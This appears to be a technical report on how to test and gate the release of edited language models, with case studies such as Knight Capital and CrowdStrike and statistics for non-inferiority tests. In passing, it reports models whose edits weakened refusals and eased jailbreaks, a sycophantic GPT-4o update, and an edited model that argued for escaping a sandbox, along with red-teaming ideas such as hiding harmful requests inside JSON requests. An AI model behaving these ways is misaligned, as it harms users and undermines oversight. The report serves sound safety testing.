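
The FDA lists three kinds of change to a medical device that it may approve in advance. A manufacturer may retrain on more data of the same kind to improve measured performance. The manufacturer may also let the device accept the same type of input from new sources, such as images from another scanner, or adapt it for a subgroup of the patients it already serves. Each change should keep the device within its intended use and at least as safe and effective as before.

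One example in the guidance is a system that highlights possible cancers in images taken with a special drug. Its plan allows the manufacturer to make detection faster, provided that sensitivity (the share of real lesions it finds) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it doesn't highlight) stay above a set level. The manufacturer retrains the model, which then processes images 20% faster with statistically equivalent accuracy. The manufacturer can release this version without a new submission but must document the change. Later, the manufacturer wants to use the system with a different dose of the drug. That change isn't in the plan and could affect safety, so the manufacturer must submit it to the FDA.

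A change can also lose its advance approval if the manufacturer departs from the protocol or the new version misses a pass mark. The guidance includes a flowchart for these decisions (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). A change that loses approval usually needs a new submission, because the plan contains only changes that would otherwise have needed one. The plan applies to one version of the device, so if the manufacturer makes some other significant change, it has to request the plan again.

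The same structure could work for a family of routine model edits. The guidance covers medical devices, so a company would have to adopt the idea voluntarily and have its own reviewers take the FDA's role. For steering vectors that control output format, a plan might contain the following.

| Part of the plan | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Vectors that make one named baseline model answer in JSON, XML or CSV, added at a fixed layer and below a fixed strength |
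| Modification protocol | How engineers build each vector, and tests of format, general ability, refusals and resistance to jailbreaks, with limits set in advance |
| Impact assessment | Each vector against the unedited baseline, and the combinations that users could encounter |
| Changes that need a full review | A new baseline model, a different layer, a vector meant to change refusals, or any failed test |

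The plan would also need to limit how many vectors can be active at once. Ten vectors make 45 pairs but 1,013 combinations of two or more, too many to test thoroughly.

Advance approval should cover the method and the limits, and each new vector should still be tested. A company would consider an edit like Xiong and colleagues' JSON vector routine, yet that vector weakened refusals. Approving JSON vectors by their purpose alone would have allowed it.

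### Knight Capital: one server out of eight

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. In July 2012 it installed new code in its order router, the program that splits customers' orders and sends them to exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what went wrong.

The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. The engineers reused the flag that had switched Power Peg on. Power Peg had counted the shares it traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg.

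Staff installed the new code on a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second person checked the installation, and no written procedure required a check.

On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which no longer had a mechanism to stop it. It generated more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

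The company had a chance to prevent this, because an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened. The emails weren't designed as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

While the system was still trading, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers still held Power Peg, and incoming orders still carried the flag, so all seven began to fail in the same way as the eighth.

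The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under its market access rule. A staged rollout reveals a fault only if the early stages receive the traffic that triggers it. Knight's staged installation probably gave little warning, because the trading programme that used the new code didn't start until 1 August.

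A company that serves an edited model from many machines could make the same mistake. Suppose a setting called "style vector" used to load one vector and now loads another, but one server still has the old file. Some users will get the old behaviour. Nothing will crash, and the text will be fluent, so the fault could last much longer than 45 minutes. As a precaution against such errors in aviation, the FAA wants software that crews load onto aircraft to have a part number they can verify after loading, and protection against partial loading. The equivalent for a model would be to confirm that every server has the approved weights, vectors and settings.

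### CrowdStrike: an update that was "not code"

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that runs deep inside Windows and other operating systems. In 2024 the company updated Falcon in two ways, by changing its code and by sending it new content that described suspicious behaviour to look for. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) shows that the company treated these two kinds of update differently.

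CrowdStrike ran automated and manual tests on new code, then released it to its own computers, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Engineers stress-tested each new type of content once, when they introduced it. A program called the Content Validator then checked each content update before release. The company didn't release content in stages.

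On 19 July 2024, a CrowdStrike content update crashed Windows computers around the world. Healthcare IT News' *CrowdStrike all but assures Capitol Hill* reports figures of 8.5 million devices and $5.4 billion in losses, cited at a congressional hearing. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this didn't repair the computers that had already crashed. It took until 29 July to bring about 99% of Windows sensors back online.

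CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a mismatch between the definition of this type of content, which listed 21 inputs, and the code on customers' computers, which supplied only 20. The mismatch had caused no trouble in tests or earlier updates because they accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never had to read it. The July update required a specific value, so the program tried to read an input that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

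The validator checked the file against the definition, which listed 21 inputs, so it passed the update even though the code supplied only 20. Loading the file on a test computer would very probably have revealed the problem. The company instead relied on the stress test from March, the validator and four earlier updates that had worked.

In both reports, CrowdStrike describes this content as configuration data, "not code or a kernel driver". That is technically correct, but the content still crashed computers. In *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (2024), Meyers told Congress that the company now releases content to gradually larger groups and can roll it back if a problem appears. CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec* quotes him as saying "we are now treating the content updates as code".

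A steering vector is also easy to mistake for mere configuration because it's a short list of numbers stored in a file outside the model's weights, and a company can replace it without releasing a new model. An automatic check could confirm that the file has 1,600 numbers and names a valid layer. Every harmful vector described so far could pass this kind of check, because the harm appears only when the model runs with the vector added. Approval of the software that adds vectors doesn't cover the next vector, just as CrowdStrike's stress test in March did not cover the update in July.

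The standards don't support lighter treatment of configuration changes. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) includes configuration data among the things an impact analysis should address, especially when the data turns functions on or off. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense page on CM-3 also includes configuration settings.

CrowdStrike used a lighter process because attackers change their methods quickly, and a late defence may be useless. AI companies sometimes want speed for similar reasons, as Anthropic did with its first Fable 5 safeguard. But better checks don't have to make updates rare. After CrowdStrike tightened its reviews, it was still releasing 10 to 12 content updates a day, according to IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024).

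Staged release may help less with a model edit than it would have helped CrowdStrike. A crashed computer stops reporting within minutes, so a small first group would have exposed the fault. A vector that makes jailbreaks easier produces no such signal, and ordinary users may even prefer the edited model, as they did with the GPT-4o update. Someone therefore needs to look for specific kinds of harm at each stage of the rollout, and the edit still needs to pass safety tests beforehand.

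### Does the comparison hold for neural networks?

Impact analysis is valuable because it lets engineers show that a change can't affect certain components, such as the cabin lights in the last row of the altitude example, and leave them alone. To do this, they need to know how the components connect. The FAA notes that analyzing these connections relies on good design practice, such as specifying each component's interfaces and dependencies.

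A language model's layers aren't modules in this sense. No specification assigns grammar to one layer and refusals to another, and an edit at one layer changes the input to every later one. Once the edit changes a word of the answer, it also affects the earlier layers, because all the layers process that word before the model generates the next one. Conventional impact analysis would therefore mark the whole model as affected.

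Aviation engineers can respond to that result by retesting everything, because their software has written requirements and they can link each one to a test. Most of what a language model does has no written requirement. OpenAI's Model Spec and similar documents describe in general terms how a model should behave, but they don't list the facts it should know or the ways someone might phrase a harmful request. Testing every input is also impossible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten tokens.

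Aviation engineers can't test every input, so they also measure how much of the code their tests exercise. This measure is almost useless for a neural network. In a standard model, where every token passes through every weight matrix, a one-word greeting runs practically all of the code, so a test suite could reach full coverage without including any harmful requests.

Knight's and CrowdStrike's software had modules and interfaces, but both companies still missed connections that mattered. CrowdStrike had a written definition of the interface, and its code didn't match it. The contrast between ordinary software and AI models is therefore easy to exaggerate, and the main difference is in what can be checked after a failure. CrowdStrike could prevent that exact fault from recurring by adding a check that the number of inputs in the code matches the number in the definition. After Korznikov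 and colleagues found that a "brand identity" feature could break refusals, no comparable check could show which other features would do the same.

Developers can sometimes design an edit so that part of the old analysis still applies. If a conditional steering system adds its vector only when a prompt passes a threshold, the model makes exactly the same calculation as before for every other prompt. Similarly, if a company loads an adapter for only one customer, the model is unchanged for everyone else. The condition that turns on the edit is a gate that works like an interface, and engineers can test whether it opens at the right times. The gate doesn't limit what the edit does once it is active, and an attacker may be able to open it deliberately, but there is still good reason to prefer a gated edit over one that acts on every input.

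For everything beyond the gate, the best available substitute is to test behaviour directly and set limits in advance. The FDA's plans are a precedent, because many of the devices they cover use machine learning and also lack neat internal modules. The FDA asks for acceptable performance on tests chosen beforehand, and it suggests "guardrails" to define how far automatic updates may go. It doesn't require the maker of a cancer detector to prove which parts of the network a retraining run left unchanged.

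I find this reply persuasive for narrow tasks, but it is weaker for a general-purpose model.

The cancer detector does one task, so its makers can test it by measuring sensitivity and specificity on labelled images. A language model has far more uses, and a good result on one kind of prompt is little evidence of a good result on another. In tests by Goyal and Daumé, steering barely changed one model's safety score on plain harmful requests but halved its score on jailbreaks, so a limit on the first score would not have caught the damage.

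A model developer can use impact analysis to decide which tests to add, but it seldom justifies leaving any out. An engineer who edits a fact about a company knows to test the model's other facts about that company. But unless a gate stops the edit from applying to unrelated prompts, the engineer can't show that it leaves the model's refusals unchanged, and has to test them again.

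## Which tests should an edited model pass before release?

An edited model should pass eight kinds of test, from a check that the edit works to an open-ended comparison with the baseline model. No single kind is enough, because nearly every failure described so far got past at least one reasonable test. No standard prescribes this set. It is recommended based on those failures, and the evidence is much stronger for some kinds of test than for others.

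| Layer | What to run | A failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Intended effect | The request in many wordings, with the model writing freely | An edit that works only when the test supplies part of the answer |
| Nearby and unrelated facts | Other facts about the edited subject, facts that should change with it, and facts about other subjects | A company's new chief executive is right, but its headquarters is now wrong |
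| General ability | Several benchmarks of different kinds | Common sense collapses while the MMLU score stays steady |
| Refusals | Harmful requests, and harmless ones that sound alarming | A JSON vector makes the model answer harmful requests |
| Adaptive red-teaming | New attacks, developed against the edited model | A jailbreak works that failed on the baseline |
| Honesty and sycophancy | Users who are confidently wrong, and tasks the model must report on | Flattery, as in the GPT-4o update |
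| Long conversations and tool use | Tasks with many turns and the tools users will have | The model loses track of the task or acts without permission |
| Open-ended comparison | The same ordinary prompts to both models | A change that nobody thought to test for |

### Building the layers

For a factual edit, engineers can write the second layer of tests from a list. If the edit gives a company a new chief executive, they check that the answer to which company that person runs has changed, and that the company's other facts and its competitors' chief executives have stayed the same. Most of the questions should concern the company itself, since ROME does most of its damage there. A steering vector has no subject, so the nearest equivalent is a set of prompts that resemble its target. For a JSON vector, these could be requests for XML or computer code, and questions about JSON that need a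 prose answer.

The refusal tests need both harmful and harmless requests because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones. Engineers should also report results for plain requests and jailbreaks separately, since an average could hide the gap Goyal and Daumé found between them.

Replaying old jailbreaks tests the edited model only against known attacks. Red-teamers should know what the edit does so they can try related attacks, such as hiding a harmful request inside a request for JSON. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, recommends turning successful attacks into repeatable tests for later versions. Zhou's framework also includes privacy and bias tests, which a company in medicine or finance would need to add to the eight layers. The bias tests use pairs of prompts that differ only in a detail such as the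 patient's age or ethnicity.

Testers can run a simple check for sycophancy by asking each factual question twice, once neutrally and once as a user who insists on a wrong answer, and counting how often the model gives in. If the model carries out tasks, they can compare its report of what it did with a log of its actions.

The evidence is thinnest for long conversations. A steering vector can act on every token, and the model then rereads its own altered text, so a small shift could build up over many turns, though it could also fade. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, tested a marketing assistant with multi-turn and tool-using tasks, and the assistant's score for keeping track of context stayed at 100% in all 38 runs. Because the score never dropped, these runs don't show whether the test would detect a fault.

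### How to look for unexpected changes

The first seven layers can catch only failures that someone anticipated. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) built a four-step automated method for finding the rest, described in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*.

1. Matched prompts. The researchers sort a bank of prompts into groups by topic and give the same prompts to both models under the same settings.
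2. Proposed differences. For each group, GPT-5 reads 20 answers from each model and describes how they differ in about 100 words or fewer. This description is a hypothesis.
3. Blinded validation. A cheaper model, Qwen3-Next-80B, acts as judge. It reads the hypothesis and one new answer, without knowing which model wrote it, and scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the baseline. It does this up to 400 times per hypothesis.
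4. False-discovery control. A statistical test removes hypotheses that may have done well by luck.

The last step is necessary because the method tests so many hypotheses. If two models were identical and each of 135 hypotheses had a 5% chance of passing, about seven would pass. The researchers use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the hypotheses from smallest p-value to largest. A p-value is the probability of a result at least that strong if the description were useless. The procedure finds the last hypothesis in the ranking whose p-value is at most 0.05 × rank / 135, then accepts it and all those before it. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted hypotheses should be false.

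The strength of a hypothesis is its AUC, the probability that the judge, given one answer from each model, scores the baseline's answer higher. An AUC of 0.5 means the judge does no better than chance, and 1 means it always scores the baseline's answer higher.

Pope and colleagues first checked whether the method could find changes they had planted. They told one copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to answer as a person with a certain trait, such as an interest in power or a belief in Hinduism, and compared it with an unmodified copy. They did this four times for each of 36 traits, using prompts about the other 35. In every run, at least one accepted hypothesis identified the trait, and on average 65% of the prompt groups produced such a hypothesis.

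Opposition to LGBTQ rights was the hardest trait to identify. Only 10% of groups found it, probably because the model tended not to express it. A persona in the prompt affects most of a model's output, so these changes were probably easier to find than the side effects of a small edit would be.

### What ten ROME edits changed

Pope and colleagues made ten ROME edits, one after another, to Llama-3-8B. One was meant to make the model state that Abel Seyler was living in Tirana, Albania, when he died. By the usual measures, the edits worked. Accuracy on the edited facts rose from 35.8% to 98.3% for both original and reworded questions. Results on a standard personality test, which measures how likely a model is to answer "Yes" or "No" to statements about 135 traits, shifted by an average of only about 1.5 percentage points.

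The models' free-form answers differed much more. The table shows how many hypotheses passed validation for the ROME edits and for two other changes, averaged over three runs.

| Change to the model | Personality statements (135 hypotheses) | Unfinished sentences from Wikipedia (50) | Questions about misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
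| Ten ROME edits | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The edited model kept bringing up the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. When asked to complete sentences about entertainers, it often described them as exiles, political prisoners or human rights campaigners. It also turned open questions into quizzes and rating scales, perhaps because the edits were written as test questions. Finally, it more readily justified harm and deception. When prompted about escaping a sandbox (a restricted test environment), the original model discussed safety engineering, while the edited one more often described imprisonment and argued for escape.

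The evidence for the topic drift is strong. The hypothesis about entertainers had an AUC of 0.88 on its own group of prompts, and the places match the content of the edits. The evidence for the ethical shift is much weaker. The published examples have AUCs of about 0.58 to 0.61, so the judge would often be wrong about a single pair of answers. A hypothesis can also combine several differences, as the one about deception does by mentioning religious and psychological language, and the judge may have relied on that language. When the team repeated the analysis with two other judges, the average number of accepted hypotheses per prompt bank fell from 29 to 14 with one and 17 with the other.

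This was also a single set of edits to a small model without chat training, so it doesn't show how often ten edits cause such changes. Still, it weakens the argument that unchanged benchmark scores show a few edits to be harmless, since a developer who relied on those scores would probably have missed the Albanian politics.

The unlearning test compared Llama-2-7B with a version trained to forget Harry Potter. No hypothesis about the personality prompts passed, so the method doesn't report false differences every time it compares two models. But on the Wikipedia sentences, the retrained model left more blanks, gave vaguer completions and made more factual errors. The effect was mild (the highest AUC was 0.64), and none of the accepted hypotheses mentioned Harry Potter. A tester who used only the personality prompts would have missed these differences.

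Cost is a poor reason to skip this layer of testing. Fees for the outside models are about $0.09 per hypothesis. At the slightly higher average for the ROME edits, all 200 hypotheses cost about $20, not counting the computing needed to generate the answers.

The method's main weakness is that it is likely to miss rare failures. If an edit ruins one answer in 1,000, there is only a 2% chance that the 20 answers GPT-5 reads will include a ruined one. The method also can't replace red-teaming or tests of long conversations, because it samples ordinary behaviour and judges single answers of at most 112 tokens.

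Real users' prompts help fill some of the gaps. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared pairs of models on 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They found that a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used tables in 13.9% of answers, compared with 0.7% for the stable version, a difference that Google had not documented. They also identified harmful advice from a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, although it appeared in only 3.4% of the comparisons. But they missed the planted change in a third model, which had learned to assume that its user was a woman but hardly ever showed this in its answers to these prompts.

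### Why the tests must use the served configuration

The tests should run on the exact configuration users will get, including the weights at the numerical precision the company serves, the system prompt, the sampling settings, every other active edit and any external filters. Engineers should also repeat the refusal tests without the filters, because a good filter can hide damage to the model.

Companies often compress a model before serving it, by storing each weight with fewer bits (quantisation) or by setting some weights to zero (pruning). Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues tested 417 combinations of compression, knowledge editing and unlearning in *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024). In their main experiments, on Llama-3-8B, edits generally worked less well as compression increased. With quantisation, edit performance fell most steeply between four and two bits per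 weight.

Rounding is one likely reason. Suppose a compressed model can store only multiples of 0.1. If an edit raises a weight from 0.51 to 0.54, both values round to 0.5 and the edit disappears. If it raises another weight from 0.54 to 0.57, the stored value jumps from 0.5 to 0.6, more than three times the intended change. Testing the uncompressed model would miss both problems.

The order of the steps also matters. Kolbeinsson and colleagues measure this by applying two changes in both orders and taking the difference in success. If an edit succeeds 90% of the time when compression comes first and 60% when it comes second, the order sensitivity is 30 points. Editing first worked better with the quantisation method GPTQ, but compressing first worked better with AWQ, another quantisation method. MMLU scores were a poor indicator of whether the changes had worked together.

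System prompts can have a similar effect, since ordinary task instructions made edits less reliable in tests by Yang and colleagues. A company that serves the same edited weights with five system prompts has five configurations to test, although it can run the full set of tests on one and a shorter set on the others.

### Why separately approved edits need a joint test

Changes that look good separately can do harm together, as in the GPT-4o update. The invented refusal scores from earlier show how large the combined effect of several steering vectors could be. The model refuses any request that scores above 1, and plain harmful requests score 3 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Three teams each add a vector that lowers the score by 0.4. The company rejects any vector that raises the share of harmful requests answered by more than 5 percentage points.

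| Active vectors | Average score | Harmful requests answered | Increase over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 2.3% | – |
| Any one | 2.6 | 5.5% | 3.2 points |
| Any two | 2.2 | 11.5% | 9.2 points |
| All three | 1.8 | 21.2% | 18.9 points |

Each vector passes alone, but their combined increase is almost four times the limit. The three separate increases add up to only 9.6 points. The combined increase is larger because each vector moves more requests close to the threshold, where the next vector can push them over.

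A company needs to test only the combinations of edits its users can encounter. The simplest rule is to test each new edit on top of all the edits already in service, and to compare the result with the previous release and, as in the FDA's plans, with the unedited baseline. If users can switch edits on and off, the company can block the combinations it hasn't tested.

### From test results to a release gate

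A release gate is a rule that stops a deployment when a test fails. The 2026 proposals for language model release gates mostly cover changes to prompts or model versions, but they are fairly easy to adapt to direct edits.

Zhou recommends a frozen regression suite, a fixed set of important cases and past failures that runs automatically whenever the model, prompt or reference documents change. An edit or a new steering strength should trigger it too. The suite checks for broken requirements, such as a new factual error or a weaker refusal, so the edited model's wording can differ from the baseline's.

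*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) is written for companies that build on a hosted model and may not know when the provider changes it. The company writes down what it needs, groups its tests by risk and sets a separate pass threshold for each group. A coding assistant might have to pass 95% of its database tests, produce valid JSON every time and never write code that fails a security check. If the company used a single average score, better database results could hide a JSON failure. Customers could also use these tests to look for unannounced edits, but they would probably miss a change as narrow as the first Fable 5 safeguard unless their tests covered the affected topic.

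In a small trial with 25 coding prompts and several Claude models, Chishti and colleagues found that results on database and authentication tasks stayed fairly stable, while results on JSON tasks got worse in some newer versions. One database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4, then failed one of them the next day. They suspect the provider changed the model without announcing it, but with only three to five runs per prompt, random variation could also explain the failure.

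The marketing assistant gives better evidence for separate limits. Maiorano promoted a version only if it met all five limits, and rejected it if any score fell below 70% of its limit. Engineers reviewed the rest. Two of the 38 runs led to rejection. In both, the assistant completed all its tasks but cited evidence in only half of the answers that needed it. Without the citation test, the gate would have released both versions. These were the first two runs and had the same fault, so they show that the citation limit was useful but provide little evidence about the other four.

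A test suite needs new questions to stay current, but adding them makes scores hard to compare. The assistant's success rate tended to fall as its main question bank grew from 59 tests to 133, probably because the new questions were harder. A company can keep scores comparable by keeping a fixed core of tests and running the baseline on every question it adds.

### Planting faults to test the gate

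If a release test has never rejected a model, the models may all have been good, or the test may not work. Engineers can check by running the test on a version they know to be bad. In a related practice called mutation testing, software developers make small faulty changes to a program and count how many their tests detect. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) uses a language model to write faults that a program's basic tests may miss, then runs the undetected faults against a larger set of tests. Any fault that the larger set detects reveals a gap in the basic tests.

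*LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) applied the idea in a release gate for a system that sorts support tickets. On each of two datasets, the gate rejected a prompt that lacked important safety rules and another that biased where tickets went. On customer-support tickets, the biased prompt improved sorting accuracy by 7 percentage points and the overall workflow score by 3, but reduced policy compliance by 8. A gate that checked only the first two scores would have accepted this prompt.

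On the second dataset, however, the biased prompt changed the scores by only 1 to 3 points, which is one or two tickets out of 60. A gate that reacts to such small differences may also reject many good versions. The experiment couldn't measure how often this would happen, because all four planted cases were faulty.

For edited models, a set of planted faults could include these:

| Planted version | Layer that should fail |
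|---|---|
| A ROME edit that damages other facts about its subject | Nearby facts |
| Enough weight edits to harm reasoning but not MMLU | General ability |
| A weak compliance vector | Harmful requests or red-teaming |
| A strong refusal vector | Harmless requests |
| A sycophancy vector | Honesty and sycophancy |
| The baseline itself, labelled as an edited model | None |

The last row measures false alarms. Engineers should keep the planted versions away from the serving system, and the people who run the gate shouldn't know which versions are faulty.

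The expected answers in a test also need to come from a source other than the edited model. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) describes an experiment with more than 60,000 planted software faults, in which a substantial fraction of the AI-written tests treated the faulty behaviour as correct. The same could happen if an edited model wrote its own regression tests. For example, a model edited to say that a company had moved to Paris would write "Paris" in the answer key even if it hadn't.

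### What does comparing the models' internals add?

An internal comparison can reveal changes that seldom appear in a model's answers. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that two models give to every possible next token, not only the tokens they choose. Suppose an edit raises the probability of "Tirana" in unrelated text from 0.001% to 0.1%. Testers would need about 1,000 samples at that position to see the word once on average, but a single comparison of the scores would show the hundredfold increase.

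Other methods compare activations. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) look for directions that differ between the original and fine-tuned versions of a model. They tested ten models with 1 to 9 billion weights, including some that had learned false facts, and found directions that caused the new behaviour. Comparing activations might also have revealed the hidden assumption about the user's gender that Kempf and colleagues missed.

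These methods mostly look for what fine-tuning changed inside a model, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that it can be hard to tell which features come from the fine-tuning itself. A developer who applies a steering vector or a ROME edit already knows the exact change, but not which prompts it affects or whether the effect is harmful.

ROME's update formula can help with the first question. Engineers can compute (C⁻¹k)ᵀx, the number that scales the edit's effect on an input x, for every token in a large sample of real prompts. The edit changes that layer's output most on the prompts with the largest values, positive or negative, so testers can read the model's answers to those first. This would take much less compute than generating answers to the whole sample, though nobody seems to have measured how many side effects it would find.

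Comparing a model's internals before and after an edit can help testers choose what to test, but the size of an internal change doesn't reliably show how harmful its effects are. A small change may lead the model to give a harmful answer where it previously refused, while a large one may only alter the formatting. Finding little internal change therefore doesn't justify skipping the refusal tests.

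## How large a change in test results should block release?

The acceptable drop in performance differs from test to test. The company should set a limit for each important test in advance, called the non-inferiority margin, and release the edit only if the results rule out a larger drop. This rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a test too small or too noisy to rule out a larger drop blocks the edit.

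The method comes from drug trials. Nobody has set standard margins for model edits, and the one-point margin used below is only an example.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't show safety

Blocking release only when a drop is statistically significant can let harmful edits through. Suppose a model refuses 98 of 100 harmful requests before an edit and 96 afterwards, because three answers changed from refusal to compliance and one changed the other way. If the edit had no overall effect, at least three of four changes would still be towards compliance 31% of the time (5/16), so the drop isn't significant. But harmful answers have doubled from two to four, and the results are also consistent with a true fall in the refusal rate of about 5 percentage points.

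Blocking release only for significant harm rewards weak testing, because a smaller test is less likely to find a significant drop. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives an example where the true loss is 20 points, the tolerance is 5 and the standard error is 10. A company using this rule would release the model 56% of the time, compared with 0.08% if it used a non-inferiority test.

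Another simulation covered a model tested on 32 separate groups of tasks, with 512 examples in each. The model had lost 2.2 points on one group, where the tolerance was 2. The "no detected harm" rule allowed release in 99.7% of trials, and the non-inferiority test allowed it in 2.6%. Only the non-inferiority test enforced the limit, though exceeding it by 0.2 points would have done little extra damage.

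A non-inferiority test starts by assuming that the new version is unacceptable. In the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the hypothesis to disprove is that the new drug is worse than the existing one by at least the margin. Researchers disprove it by showing that the upper end of a confidence interval for the loss is below the margin. That guidance covers only effectiveness, but the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) also applies the method to safety, where a trial must rule out an unacceptable increase in the risk of side effects. A fall in refusals is closer to an increase in side effects than to a loss of effectiveness.

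### A worked example with 400 harmful requests

Suppose engineers send the same 400 harmful requests to the baseline and the edited model.

| | Edited model refuses | Edited model complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline refuses | 382 | 10 | 392 |
| Baseline complies | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 384 | 16 | 400 |

Twelve answers changed. If the edit had no overall effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability that at least ten of the 12 would go towards compliance is

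(66 + 12 + 1) / 2¹² = 79/4096 ≈ 0.019.

The three numbers in brackets are the numbers of ways to get ten, eleven or twelve changes towards compliance. This exact paired test shows that the drop is probably real, but it doesn't measure the size of the drop.

The measured loss is (10 − 2)/400, or 2 percentage points. Its standard error is √[(12/400 − 0.02²)/400], about 0.86 points. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the loss is 2 + 1.645 × 0.86 ≈ 3.4 points. The edit fails a one-point margin and would also fail a three-point margin, even though the measured loss was two points.

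Pairing the answers makes the test more precise. If the engineers had ignored which answers came from the same request, the bound would have been about 4.0 points.

A loss can also be real but acceptable. If a test on 10,000 requests measured a loss of half a point, with 3% of answers changing, the true loss would probably lie between 0.2 and 0.8 points. The edited model would almost certainly be worse, but the loss would still be within a one-point margin.

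### How many prompts does a test need?

If six answers had changed in each direction, the measured loss would have been zero, but the bound would still have been 1.4 points. A test of 400 prompts is too small for a one-point margin when 3% of answers change. The approximate number needed is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (f − d²) / (M − d)²,

where f is the share of answers that change, d is the true loss and M is the margin. The 1.645 limits the chance of passing an edit whose loss equals the margin to 5%. The 0.842 gives an acceptable edit an 80% chance of passing. The table uses f = 3% and a one-point margin.

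| True effect on refusals | Prompts needed, rounded up to the next ten |
|---|---|
| Gain of 0.5 points | 830 |
| No change | 1,860 |
| Loss of 0.5 points | 7,420 |
| Loss of 1 point | No number is enough |

Both drug regulators normally use a 2.5% error rate instead of 5%, which would raise the second figure to 2,360. The steering studies used much smaller safety benchmarks, with 400 requests from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench, so a company that wants a one-point margin will usually have to write or collect more requests.

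For the most dangerous requests, a company may decide to accept no harmful answers. Even if a test finds none, the true rate may not be zero. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no harmful answers in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n (the rule of three). After 400 harmless answers, the true rate could still be 0.75%, and ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 harmless answers. These estimates apply only to requests like those in the test, and an attacker will search for requests that do produce harmful answers.

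### Which tests should block a release?

If reviewers run 20 independent checks for harm, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, a harmless edit has a 64% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). They could cut this to about 5% by lowering each check's false-alarm rate to 0.25%, but each check would then miss more real harm.

When an edit must pass every non-inferiority test, the company doesn't need to correct for the number of tests, because an edit that is unacceptable on one test has at most a 5% chance of passing that test. But each added test makes a harmless edit more likely to be blocked. If a harmless edit has an 80% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it has only about a 1% chance of passing them all. To raise this to 80%, each test would need about 4,640 prompts instead of 1,860.

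This is a good reason to have few blocking tests and make the rest advisory. A blocking test should cover a harm serious enough to stop a release, with a fixed margin and enough prompts that a good edit is likely to pass. Reviewers can use advisory tests to decide what to examine next. The open-ended comparison by Pope and colleagues works well as an advisory test, because the small share of false findings it allows only adds some follow-up work.

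The company still needs a process for considering advisory results in the release decision. Otherwise managers may overrule them, as happened with the testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update. If an advisory finding suggests serious harm, the company should hold the release until someone has tested the finding on new prompts.

### Judges, sampling and reused tests

The calculations above assume that the judge labels every answer correctly. The FDA warns that careless measurement in a non-inferiority trial can hide a real difference and so produce a false pass, whereas in most experiments it makes a real effect harder to prove. If a judge misses 30% of the harmful answers from both models, a true loss of 2 points is measured as 1.4 points.

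Judge error is a bigger problem when the edit changes how often it occurs. Suppose a steering vector that makes a model answer in JSON instead of prose also raises its rate of harmful answers from 2% to 4%. If the judge detects 90% of harmful answers in prose but only 45% in JSON, the measured rate will be 1.8% for both the original and the edited model. People should therefore check a sample of answers from each model, and every answer that changed, without knowing which model wrote them.

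The European Medicines Agency calls a trial's ability to detect a real difference its *assay sensitivity*. On scientific grounds, the agency prefers trials to include a placebo group, so researchers can confirm that the trial detects a drug known to work. Engineers can do a similar check for a model edit by testing the planted faults described earlier alongside it.

Most products choose words partly at random, so some answers will differ even between two runs of the baseline. Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, trained a small model to predict what short programs print, and tested it by always taking the most probable next token. Two runs of the unmodified model then agreed on all 889 test items. Always taking the most probable token isolates the effect of a change, but it can miss harm that users would encounter. A request with a 5% chance of a harmful answer will usually look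 safe in one trial, yet an attacker who sends it ten times has about a 40% chance of success. Engineers should sample several answers per prompt with the settings users get, then average them for each prompt, because five answers to each of 400 prompts are not 2,000 independent results.

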